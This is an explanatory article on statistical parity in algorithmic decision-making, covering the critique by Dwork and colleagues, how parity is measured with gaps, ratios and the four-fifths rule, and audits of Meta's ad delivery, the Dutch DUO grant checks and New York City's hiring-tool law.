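# Statistical parity as a fairness criterion and the critique by Dwork and colleagues

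## What statistical parity is and what the critique says

Statistical parity is a fairness criterion for systems that sort people, such as those that decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a university place or a particular advertisement. A system meets it when members of a protected group receive each outcome at the same rate as everyone else. In the technical literature, the protected group is written as S. The familiar protected groups in US law are defined by race, sex, religion and disability.

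Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, 200 in S and 800 outside it, and interviews 40 people from S and 160 of the others. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Here it is 20 per cent for both groups, so parity holds. This calculation doesn't measure how good the applicants are. The base rate is the share of a group that has the quality the employer is looking for. Here it is 50 per cent in both groups, or 100 strong candidates in S and 400 outside it. Equal base rates make this an easy case for parity, and much of the argument over the criterion concerns groups whose base rates differ.

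Statistical parity has many other names. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, adds "disparate impact". That last name can be confusing, because US lawyers use it for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is not justified by need.

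In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) argued that a system can satisfy statistical parity exactly and still treat people unfairly. Much later work starts from this criticism. Dwork and colleagues also saw why parity is attractive, starting with the fact that a simpler idea fails.

### Why deleting the group field fails

A simpler idea is to delete the field that records group membership so that the system cannot use it. Dwork and colleagues call this "fairness through blindness". It fails because other data still reveal group membership, a problem known as redundant encoding. Makhlouf and colleagues give the examples of a home address and the name of a college, which can stand in for race.

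Nobody has to intend this. When the textbook was written, visiting pinterest.com was slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One visit barely helps in guessing a person's sex, but a browsing history holds many such clues, and a classifier that combines enough of them can guess with high accuracy. If group membership improved the system's predictions before the field was deleted, retraining will draw the same information from the remaining features and produce essentially the same rule.

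The more data a system reads, the more likely that data is to contain a good substitute for a deleted field. A short application form with carefully chosen questions may contain none. Even then, according to *Classification*, deletion can do harm, as with medicines whose proper use depends on race because race correlates with an underlying cause. Dwork and colleagues were worried about systems that read years of online activity. They cite an informal study known as "Gaydar", which used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting the relevant fields from his own Facebook profile would almost certainly not have hidden it.

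Advertising platforms later tried a version of blindness on a large scale. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) describes how they cut back the targeting options for housing, employment and credit advertisements after reports that advertisers could use demographic options to discriminate. Audits then found that Meta's delivery algorithms, which decide who sees an advertisement, still skewed housing and job advertisements by race and gender, even when the advertiser had chosen a demographically balanced audience. The auditors worked from outside the company, so they could not tell how much of the skew came from inferred group membership and how much from other factors, such as the price of reaching different users.

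### What parity hides

If information about a protected attribute cannot be fully removed from the inputs, one can define fairness in terms of the decisions instead. A University of Washington lesson on fairness presents this as common practice, because ignoring the attribute does not guarantee fairness. Statistical parity is the simplest such definition.

Statistical parity also has a property that appeals to people who work on privacy, as Dwork did before turning to fairness. Dwork and colleagues state in Proposition 3.1 that, under parity, members of S are as likely as anyone else to receive any given outcome, and someone who learns only a person's outcome learns nothing about whether that person belongs to S. The interview example shows how these are connected. Of the 200 people the employer interviews, 40 belong to S, and of the 800 it turns away, 160 do. Both shares are one in five,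 the same as among all applicants, so knowing whether someone got an interview doesn't help anyone guess whether that person belongs to S.

A later decision maker who sees only the outcome therefore cannot use it to discriminate against S. Any rule based only on the list of interviewees, even one designed to harm S, will affect both groups at the same rate. In this sense parity neutralises redundant encoding, because the outcome does not reveal group membership even though the applicants' files may contain many clues to it. The protection ends when the later decision maker has other information, as an interviewer does after meeting the applicant or an advertiser does after seeing who clicks.

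*Classification* mentions two reasons for parity's popularity. One is the moral view that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance. The other, "more mundane" reason is that the criterion is often the easiest to handle mathematically and in code. For instance, if a system's scores follow the same distribution in both groups, any single cut-off will produce equal selection rates, so nobody has to check each one.

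### The advertising network and the credit card company

The concern with hiding membership makes more sense in online advertising, the setting Dwork and colleagues had in mind. In August 2010, The Wall Street Journal's front-page article *On the Web’s Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only* described a company called [x+1] that could profile a stranger from a single click. The company correctly identified one visitor as a young parent in Colorado Springs who lived on about $50,000 a year, shopped at Wal-Mart and rented children's videos. Capital One, a credit card company, used [x+1]'s calculations to choose instantly which cards to show first-time visitors to its website. Capital One said that it did not use the full array of the technology and that visitors could still look at and apply for any card, according to Fox News' *Online, Advertisers Know All But Your Name*, a condensed version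 of the story.

Dwork and colleagues turned this into a model with two parties. An advertising network holds the data about individuals. A vendor, such as the credit card company, wants those individuals sorted and states how much it would lose by showing each person each advertisement. The network then assigns people to advertisements to minimize the vendor's loss while obeying a fairness rule. The model treats the network as trusted and the vendor as untrusted. Dwork and colleagues feared that a card company would use such data to steer minorities towards worse offers, whether or not anyone had told it who belonged to a minority.

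Dwork and colleagues distrust the vendor throughout the paper. An appendix, "Catalog of Evils," lists the practices that a fairness rule should prevent. One is "reverse tokenism," in which a bank rejects an outstanding applicant from outside S so that it can point to that person whenever a member of S complains. Dwork defended the concern with advertising in Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), saying that people do not usually think of advertisements as deciding their options in life, but that what they are exposed to still affects them.

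A court settlement has since produced something close to this model. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the government's complaint of June 2022 alleged that Meta's system for housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, and the Department announced court oversight of it through 27 June 2026. While an advertisement runs, the system compares the make-up of the audience that has seen it with that of the audience eligible to see it, and adjusts the bids to bring the two closer. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the aim as statistical parity between the targeted and the actual audience. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta reported a significant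 improvement on their own measure after applying the system to housing advertisements for all US users.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, labelling one of each pair as housing so that the system would switch on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the mismatch between actual and eligible audience was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. However, they had to estimate the eligible audience from the same advertisements the system had adjusted, which biases that result in the system's favour. As the measured audiences moved closer to parity, advertisements reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02 per cent. These two findings do not depend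 on the estimate. Imana and colleagues attribute them to Meta's method rather than its goal, since a simpler method that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group and cost less.

### Fair to the group, unfair to the person

Parity is a form of group fairness, which compares averages across groups. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in the ways that matter for the task be treated similarly. Under this standard, the employer should give two equally strong applicants about the same chance of an interview, whichever group they come from.

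Neither kind of fairness guarantees the other. Dwork gave Quanta Magazine the example of a college that admits everyone above a single test score. The college treats applicants with the same score alike, but if two groups perform very differently on the test, their admission rates will differ too. Conversely, suppose the employer gives its 160 interviews outside S to strong candidates and its 40 interviews in S to weak ones. Both selection rates are still 20 per cent, but a strong candidate outside S has a 40 per cent chance of an interview, while an equally strong candidate in S has none.

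The clash arises only because the employer wants strong candidates. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) points out that a constant prediction satisfies parity trivially. An employer who interviewed nobody would satisfy it, with an interview rate of zero per cent for each group. A lottery that gave all 1,000 applicants the same one-in-five chance would satisfy parity in expectation and treat every individual identically, but it would be useless for finding strong candidates. Once the employer starts to choose, parity determines how many people it takes from each group but not which ones.

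Dwork and colleagues' central claim is that, because of that gap, parity can hold while the outcome is "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view. They give three examples. In reduced utility, the rule picks the wrong members of the group S because a sign of talent in the wider population means something different in S. In self-fulfilling prophecy, a decision maker picks poorly qualified members of S, and their bad record then serves to justify excluding S. In subset targeting, parity holds for S as a whole but not for parts of S, and a vendor can exploit the difference.

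These counterexamples are mostly invented, but one good counterexample is enough to refute the idea that parity guarantees fairness, even without data. They cannot show how often real systems fail in these ways, so anyone judging a particular system has to check whether it does.

Dwork and colleagues call statistical parity insufficient as a general notion of fairness, but they do not reject it. In the same passage, they credit it with neutralising redundant encodings. They also build a method, which they call "fair affirmative action", that guarantees parity to within a chosen margin and treats similar people as similarly as that guarantee allows. Dwork compared the method to the Texas policy of guaranteeing the top students of every high school a place at a state university.

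*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) cites the earlier paper by Dwork and colleagues as having already argued that parity is "seriously flawed". The earlier paper's wording was milder, although Moritz Hardt co-wrote both. The 2016 paper objects first that parity permits an employer to take qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. Its second objection is that parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that selects exactly the people who are qualified, when the share of qualified people differs between groups.

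Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria to replace statistical parity. A system meets equal opportunity when it selects qualified members of each group at the same rate. It meets equalised odds when it also selects unqualified members of each group at the same rate. The employer that fills its 40 places for S with weak candidates fails both. An employer that interviews 40 of the 100 strong candidates in S and 160 of the 400 outside it meets both criteria and statistical parity. But checking either criterion requires a record of who was qualified, and an employer rarely finds out how the 800 people it turned away would have done.

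## Measuring whether a system meets parity

Exact equality is rare outside invented examples, and many systems sort people into more than two outcomes. A usable definition therefore needs a distance and a tolerance. Dwork and colleagues use the total variation distance. For each possible outcome a, let P(a) be the share of S that receives it and Q(a) the share of the comparison group, usually everyone outside S. Take the difference between the two shares, ignore its sign, add up the differences over all outcomes and halve the total:

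D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

A system meets statistical parity "up to bias ε" when this distance is at most ε. Setting ε to zero gives exact parity.

For a yes/no decision, the formula reduces to a subtraction. If the employer interviews a share p of S and a share q of the others, it turns away 1 − p and 1 − q. The interview shares and the rejection shares both differ by |p − q|, so half the sum of these differences is |p − q|, the parity gap. If the employer interviews 40 of the 200 people in S and 160 of the 800 others, the gap is 0.20 − 0.20, or zero.

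The full formula matters when there is a third outcome. Suppose the employer also puts 10 per cent of S and 30 per cent of the others on a reserve list. It still interviews 20 per cent of each group, so it rejects 70 per cent of S and 50 per cent of the others. The interview gap is zero, but the distance is half of 0 + 20 + 20, or 20 points. Dwork and colleagues show that ε limits the gap for any combination of outcomes, so an auditor who has checked the distance need not check each combination.

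### Gap, ratio and the four-fifths rule

US employers more often use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) describe both tests, in which the gap should be at most a small ε and the ratio at least 0.8. The 0.8 threshold is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines of 1978. The US Justice Department disputed the rule's legal basis in June 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

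Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe the four-fifths rule as parity with some leeway. They say that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard constraint, and that the online demo of AIF360, a toolkit for auditing predictive models, counts parity as met when the ratio is at least 0.8. A vendor who claims "statistical parity" may therefore mean only that its tool passes the four-fifths rule.

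In the running example, exact parity and a ratio of 0.8 differ by eight interviews for S. If the employer interviews 32 people from S instead of 40, and still interviews 160 of the others, the rate for S falls from 20 to 16 per cent. The gap is then 4 percentage points and the ratio is 16/20, or exactly 0.8. If the employer has a fixed 200 interviews, the ratio falls below 0.8 after S loses only seven, because each interview S loses goes to someone outside S. The employer then interviews 33 of 200 people from S and 167 of the 800 others, a ratio of 0.79.

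The same gap can correspond to very different ratios. A gap of 4 points means a ratio of 0.95 when the rates are 80 and 84 per cent, and of 0.2 when they are 1 and 5 per cent. Unlike the gap, the ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts interviews or rejections. With 32 interviews for S, the employer interviews 16 per cent of S and 20 per cent of the others, a ratio of 0.8. It rejects 84 per cent of S and 80 per cent of the others, and the ratio of those rates is 0.95.

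When an outcome is rare, a small gap can be badly misleading. Suppose 30 of 1,000 people are selected from one group and 5 of 1,000 from another. The gap is only 2.5 points, yet 30 of the 35 people selected, or 86 per cent, come from the first group. Dwork and colleagues state in the second half of Proposition 3.1 that ε also limits the difference between the two groups' shares of the people who receive any given outcome. Here those shares are 86 and 14 per cent, about 71 points apart, so the statement cannot be right as written. A small gap doesn't guarantee that an outcome reveals little about group membership, so an auditor of a rare outcome should also report the ratio of the selection rates.

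### How large a gap a pass can hide

Counting the outcomes for these 1,000 applicants gives figures with no margin of error for this hiring round. The same figures are only an estimate of how the employer's rule would treat the next 1,000, because one round is a sample of what the rule does.

For that second question, the standard error of the gap is √(0.2 × 0.8/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/800), or about 3.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 6 points in either direction. A rule that in the long run interviews 16 per cent of S and 21 per cent of the others could easily produce the perfect result in the example, although its true ratio of 0.76 fails the four-fifths test. Conversely, with 32 interviews for S, the measured gap is 4 points with a margin of nearly 6, so an employer at the four-fifths threshold may be using a rule that meets parity exactly.

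Most of this uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Even with an unlimited number of applicants outside S, the 200 in S would leave a margin of error of 5.5 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 9,600 applicants with the same share in S, so a small employer that finds no disparity can hardly ever rule one out.

### Choices that change the answer

The running example uses interview rates among all applicants. An auditor could instead count only qualified applicants, which turns the measure into equal opportunity. If only 80 applicants in S are qualified, against 400 outside it, and the employer interviews only qualified applicants, the same 40 and 160 interviews give rates of 50 per cent for S and 40 per cent for the group outside it, which is now at a disadvantage. The auditor could also compare each group's share of interviews with its share of local residents. If S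 makes up 30 per cent of the people within commuting distance, parity would require 60 of the 200 interviews to go to S, although S supplied only a fifth of the applicants. This holds the employer responsible for who applied, which is reasonable if its own advertising kept people away and harder to defend if it didn't.

The result depends as much on the stage measured as on the population. Suppose the employer goes on to hire 4 of its 40 interviewees from S and 32 of the 160 others. The ratio is 1 at the interview but 0.5 at the job offer, where the rates, as shares of each group's applicants, are 2 and 4 per cent. An audit of the advertisement might give a third ratio.

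Many systems produce a score and leave the decision to someone else, so the auditor has to choose a cut-off score at which to compare the groups. The median is a common choice. Suppose there are 200 people in S and 800 outside it, and 50 per cent of each group scores above the median. The groups have equal rates at that cut-off. But if an employer interviews only the top 200 people, and just 10 of them are from S, the selection rates are 5 per cent for S and about 24 per cent for everyone else. Applying the total variation distance to the groups' full score distributions avoids this problem because it limits the gap at every cut-off, though it takes more data to estimate.

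A single rate for each group can also combine decisions that an auditor would rather examine separately. Bian and You give a formula for conditional statistical parity, which compares groups only among people who match on factors that count as "legitimate". Suppose the employer is filling two kinds of post, and interviews 10 per cent of engineering applicants and 30 per cent of sales applicants from either group. In S, 150 people apply for engineering and 50 for sales. Outside S, 350 apply for engineering and 450 for sales. The employer then interviews 30 people from S and 170 others, so the overall rates are 15 and 21 per cent and their ratio is 0.71, even though the ratio within each kind of post is 1.

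Which figure is the fair summary depends on why so many people in S applied for engineering. If they preferred it, the conditional figure is more informative. If the employer's recruiters steered them there, comparing people within each kind of post hides the steering. Disputes are usually about which factors are legitimate, and the formula does not determine that.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

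*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates several of these choices. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really did so. A simple set of rules gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180, with more points for vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents. Officials then reviewed the lists by hand and chose whom to investigate. The profile contained no field for ethnicity or origin.

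The main figures come from *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Of the 248,650 students with the grant in February 2014, 22.0 per cent had a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent were born outside Europe. The table shows these students' share at the next two stages and how likely they were to reach each stage compared with students of Dutch origin.

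| Stage | Share, 2014 | Relative likelihood, 2014 | Share, 2019 | Relative likelihood, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile marks student as high risk | 36.0% | 2.0 times | 37.7% | 0.9 times |
| Official picks student for a check | 63.2% | 6.2 times | 69.1% | 3.6 times |

An auditor who had tested only the algorithm in 2019 would have found near parity. This was partly because DUO assigned an "unknown" risk category when it had no address for a student's parents. Many students born outside Europe fell into this category and so never counted as high risk. Among students with a known risk category, the profile still assigned higher risk to those with a non-European background. The larger disparity arose when officials selected students. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and suggested that their working instructions could have produced the pattern, but did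 not investigate the cause.

The auditors also compared students within risk categories, which is a form of conditional parity. In 2014, high-risk students with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to face a check as high-risk students of Dutch origin. Among low-risk students, the ratio was 1.8. Both ratios are lower than the overall 6.2. Algorithm Audit warns that the categories were biased, so comparing students within them hides part of the disparity.

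DUO checked only 1.1 per cent of students, so the choice between gap and ratio matters a great deal here. The 2014 figures imply that it checked about 3.2 per cent of students with a non-European background and about 0.5 per cent of those of Dutch origin, a gap of less than 3 percentage points. If not being checked counts as the favourable decision, the impact ratio is 0.97, well above four-fifths. The process would have passed either test if applied mechanically, yet the Dutch government apologised for it in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

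Algorithm Audit had figures for every student in the scheme, so its main comparison had no sampling error. The available random samples were too small to establish whether misuse of the grant was more common in one group. Algorithm Audit did find that students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to receive a home visit that uncovered no misuse.

Algorithm Audit framed its test as a comparison of shares: does a group make up the same proportion of those selected as of the whole population? Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, call this "representativity" and prove that it is the same condition as statistical parity. Let the two groups have N₁ and N₀ members and selection rates q₁ and q₀. Representativity requires that

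N₁ / (N₁ + N₀) = q₁N₁ / (q₁N₁ + q₀N₀)

Cross-multiplying and cancelling leaves q₁ = q₀.

The two versions give the same answer about whether parity holds, but different figures for how far a system is from it. In 2014, the share of students with a non-European background among those checked was 2.9 times their share among all recipients, while they were checked at 6.2 times the rate of students of Dutch origin. Readers need to know which of these comparisons a headline figure describes.

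Bargh and colleagues say the measure is popular because it needs no record of who was actually eligible. They also urge auditors to check for differences in base rates before relying on it, because error rates can differ between groups even when selection rates are equal.

### When nobody recorded the group

DUO held no data on its students' migration background, and European data protection law restricts the collection of ethnic data. Earlier investigators therefore relied on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The accountancy firm PwC used migration statistics by postcode and could not say with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases alike.

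The national statistics office solved the problem by matching DUO's records with its own and releasing only totals. It supplied the make-up of 1,401 groups of students, with figures rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for the smallest groups. The responsible minister wrote that the bias now looked "even more pronounced than we thought". Estimates based on names had correctly shown the direction of the bias but understated its size.

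Holstege and colleagues tested a method for auditors who cannot get such figures. Their software starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which outcomes vary most. It then checks the differences between clusters on a held-back fifth of the data. It divided the 2014 students into three clusters, in which the profile had marked 3, 19 and 50 per cent as high risk. Judging by the official statistics, about 10, 17 and 41 per cent of the students in those clusters had a non-European background.

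The match is encouraging, but the test was easy. The software sorted students by the same three characteristics the profile used, so it was likely to recover much of the rule. It also could not have linked the third cluster to migration without the official statistics. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human investigation.

A more common problem is that some applicants leave the question about group membership blank. Suppose 50 people do so, in addition to the original 1,000, and the employer interviews none of them. If an auditor leaves them out, the ratio stays at 1. If all 50 belong to S, the rate for S is 40 of 250, or 16 per cent, and the ratio drops to 0.8. The auditor can quickly calculate this worst case to see whether the blanks could overturn the result.

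### New York City's mandated calculation

New York City requires the impact ratio to be calculated for some hiring software. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. None of these conditions requires the ratio to reach 0.8. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, calls Local Law 144 the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial products. It objects to the name "bias audit" because the calculation covers only one kind of bias, by race and gender.

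The rule settles most of the choices described above. The population is the people whom the tool assessed. The stage is wherever the employer uses the tool, including early screening, according to Mondaq's *NYC issues final regulations on automated employment decision tools law*. An independent auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median, according to ADP TotalSource (2026), a payroll and staffing company. As with any comparison at the median, a pass is weak evidence of parity at the cut-off the employer actually uses.

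The auditor leaves applicants whose race or sex is unknown out of the calculation but must report how many there were, as the law firm Seyfarth explains. The auditor may also drop any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, or fewer than 20 people among 1,000 applicants, according to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*. This exemption makes statistical sense because in a category of 20, a single interview moves the selection rate by 5 percentage points. The rule divides by the highest rate, so one small category with a high rate by chance can make every other category look worse. However, the exemption also means that the smallest groups may get no figure at all.

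Few audits have appeared. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city's agency had found one.

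These numbers don't show what share of employers broke the law. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* notes that the law applies only where the tool plays a predominant role in the decision. An employer can avoid the audit by leaving that role to its managers, and outsiders can't tell such an employer from one that ignored the law.

### Systems that invent people

All these measures start with real people who already belong to groups. When a model writes a story or draws a picture, there are no such people to count. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six leading language models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. The share of characters they coded as female ranged from 77 to 100 per cent across the models.

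Testing parity here requires a selection rate for women and another for men, and neither exists, because no one applied to be the character. For the comparison of shares, an auditor can count the share of women in the output but also needs a population to compare it with. Zheng and colleagues list several options: 33.0 per cent, the share of women among current US chief executives; 49.8 per cent, their share of residents; 50.0 per cent, an equal split; or no target at all. They call this the "missing-target problem", and argue that neither the prompt nor the output can determine which option to use.

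They require the evaluator to state and defend a purpose first. For a general request about the present-day world, they base the target on the residents of the place named in the prompt. Because the current workforce partly reflects past barriers to entry, they would use its make-up only where the declared aim is to reproduce that workforce. Someone who rejects this reasoning will get a different target, and the choice has a large effect on the scores. Across 51,840 generated characters, the models' output differed from the resident-based targets by 0.51 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing those targets with equal splits changed the individual scores for the same output by 0.28 to 0.36 on average.

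The difficulty comes from the task rather than the type of model. When an employer uses a language model to rank real applicants, each applicant belongs to a group, so an auditor can calculate each group's selection rate in the usual way.

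## Testing for reduced utility: are the right people chosen?

Measuring parity, even accurately, does not detect reduced utility. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which the culture of group S steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented students towards finance, while the culture of everyone else does the reverse. An organisation that wants the most talented people but knows nothing about the culture of S recruits economists, and so picks the wrong members of S.

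Suppose half of each group in the running example trained as engineers and half as economists. The table shows where the strong candidates are.

| Field | Strong in S | Strong outside S | Strong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 70 of 100 | 120 of 400 | 190 of 500 |
| Economics | 30 of 100 | 280 of 400 | 310 of 500 |

The employer interviews 40 per cent of the economists, chosen at random. That gives 40 people from S and 160 others, so both selection rates are 20 per cent and parity holds. On average, 12 of the 40 from S are strong, compared with 112 of the 160 others. If the employer had instead interviewed 40 engineers from S, an average of 28 would have been strong, and parity would still have held.

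The employer misses 16 strong candidates, but the strong members of S lose more. Each of the 100 has a 12 per cent chance of an interview, while an equally strong person outside S has a 28 per cent chance. Weak candidates fare better in S, where 28 of 100 (28 per cent) get an interview, compared with 48 of 400 (12 per cent) outside it.

Recruiting engineers from S and economists from elsewhere would remove these differences. Strong candidates in both groups would have a 28 per cent chance and weak candidates a 12 per cent chance, so equalised odds would hold as well as parity. Some individuals would still have a complaint, because the 30 strong economists in S would now have no chance, like the 120 strong engineers outside it. A person's field is only a rough sign of talent, so an employer that assessed people individually could do better than either rule.

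Dwork and colleagues stress that the errors come from ignoring membership in S. An employer can make them with accurate data and no prejudice. In the pooled figures, 62 per cent of economists are strong, compared with 38 per cent of engineers, so a model without the group field will favour economists. People outside S outnumber members of S by four to one, so the pooled figures mostly reflect their pattern, which is the opposite of the pattern in S. Hardt and colleagues add that the same failure can arise naturally when there is little or no training data about the smaller group.

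Court data from Broward County, Florida, provide a milder, real example. The COMPAS tool scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, without accounting for sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that fewer than 50 per cent of women with a score of seven reoffended, while more than 60 per cent of men with that score did. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who treats everyone with a seven alike will therefore detain some women who are less risky than men who go free. For this reason, some places, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for men and women.

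### Reaching parity without using the group

Some developers try to reach parity by using group membership to train a decision rule, but not when applying it to individuals. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) showed in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such a rule can pick the wrong people within a group.

One experiment used 2,000 invented job applicants. The men had about 11 years of experience on average and the women about 5, and past hiring had depended on experience alone. The women tended to have longer hair. An ordinary model hired women at 26 per cent of the men's rate and agreed with the past decisions 96 per cent of the time. The parity-seeking model raised the ratio to 105 per cent by favouring long hair, but its agreement with the past decisions fell to 74 per cent. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of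 experience and hired some long-haired men whom the ordinary model would have rejected.

Few employers would knowingly use hair length in a hiring model, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the exercise with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. When they applied the parity method to half of the applications, 43 people lost a place that the ordinary model would have given them. Five were women, all with other characteristics more typical of male applicants.

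Five women is a small number and the bias was artificial, but the mechanism matters more than the count. The model had no access to sex, so it favored people whose other fields resembled those of women. In these data, those fields predicted sex only a little better than guessing. With perfect redundant encoding, a sufficiently powerful model could have behaved exactly like a rule that uses sex explicitly.

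The open alternative is to set a separate cut-off score for each group. This keeps the order within each group, so no woman loses her place to a lower-scoring woman. On the admissions data, separate cut-offs matched the accuracy of the parity method with a slightly better ratio, 78.3 per cent against 77.6. They could reach almost full parity with a further drop in accuracy of less than 1 per cent. The section on the law covers whether an employer may lawfully use them.

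Separate cut-offs do not solve the employer's problem in the engineering example. If the employer's score ranks economists above engineers in both groups, the top 40 members of S will still be economists. The employer must first find out what predicts talent in S and then choose a cut-off.

### When base rates differ

Critics of parity often use "reduces utility" in a different sense. In the engineering example, the employer could have chosen better people and still kept parity. The perfect-predictor objection of Hardt and colleagues concerns unequal base rates, where no choice of people would avoid the loss of utility under parity.

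If two groups each have 100 people, with 60 qualified in the first and 40 in the second, a perfect predictor accepts only the qualified people. Its acceptance rates of 60 and 40 per cent violate statistical parity. Equalising the rates at 40 per cent means refusing 20 qualified people in the first group, while equalising them at 60 per cent means accepting 20 unqualified people in the second. Any common rate between these also produces 20 errors in total, with ten of each kind at 50 per cent.

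When the groups differ in size, the choice of rate matters more. Suppose 40 per cent of the 200 people in S are qualified, and 60 per cent of the 800 others. Accepting 60 per cent of each group means accepting 40 unqualified members of S. Accepting 40 per cent of each group means rejecting 160 qualified people outside S. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the least harmful way to reach parity is to bring the smaller group to the larger group's rate.

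Dwork and colleagues discuss a similar conflict, though not as one of their three failures. In their example, a lender has a good loan offer for people with high credit scores and a worse one for people with low scores, and nearly all of S has low scores. If the lender must satisfy parity and treat people with similar scores alike, it can do little except show everyone the same offer or choose offers by lottery, which makes the credit scores useless.

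The objection from the perfect predictor is weaker when places are scarce. Suppose the employer with 200 interviews has 80 strong candidates in S and 480 outside it. It can interview 40 from S and 160 others, all of them strong, so parity does not reduce its utility as long as one strong candidate is as good as another. Parity does reduce utility if S has fewer than 40 strong candidates, that is, if its base rate is below the 20 per cent selection rate. It also does so if the employer wants the very best candidates and these are unevenly spread between S and the other applicants.

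Parity can reduce utility even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, point out that two groups can have the same average risk but a different spread. For example, an employer's test might predict success well for people outside S but have almost no predictive value for members of S. The employer would then predict a roughly 50 per cent chance of success for every member of S, and all the predictions above 60 per cent would be for other people. Parity would require the employer to pass over some of those people for candidates about whom it knows little. In that case, a better test for S would reduce the loss of utility.

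### How large the cost was in two early studies

The two best-known estimates are old, but they show how researchers calculate the cost. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and imagined a lender that makes money only on people with less than an 18 per cent chance of default. They compared the highest profit possible under several fairness rules, applied across four racial and ethnic groups. The lender kept 69.8 per cent of the maximum profit under statistical parity and 92.8 per cent under equal opportunity for people who would not default.

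Parity therefore cost this lender about four times as much as equal opportunity. The 30 per cent loss is not an estimate of the cost to an actual bank, because Hardt and colleagues used a broad definition of default. They counted a person as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account. At the usual cut-off score for the best loan rates, about 18 per cent of people met this definition, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2 per cent. They chose the broader definition because it made the differences between fairness rules easier to see.

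Corbett-Davies and colleagues study the decision to detain defendants before trial, in which selection is the unfavourable outcome. They give each detention a benefit if it prevents a violent crime and a fixed cost c, measured in crimes prevented. If a defendant has a probability p of committing a violent crime, detention is worthwhile when p is at least c. The best rule without a fairness requirement therefore applies one cut-off to everybody. The best rule under parity detains the same share of each group, starting with the riskiest people, so the cut-offs generally differ between groups.

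They tested this on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, using their own risk model, which did not include race. Each rule had to detain 30 per cent of defendants. The single cut-off detained 40 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Under parity, 17 per cent of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single cut-off would have released. For every 1,000 defendants, parity would jail 51 low-risk people and release 51 higher-risk people in their place. The researchers estimated that parity would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9 per cent.

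That estimate is for the best possible parity rule, given the risk scores used. A county that met parity but detained the wrong members of each group would do worse. The losses were smaller when parity was conditional on the number of past convictions: 10 per cent of the people detained were low risk, and the estimated rise in crime was 4 per cent.

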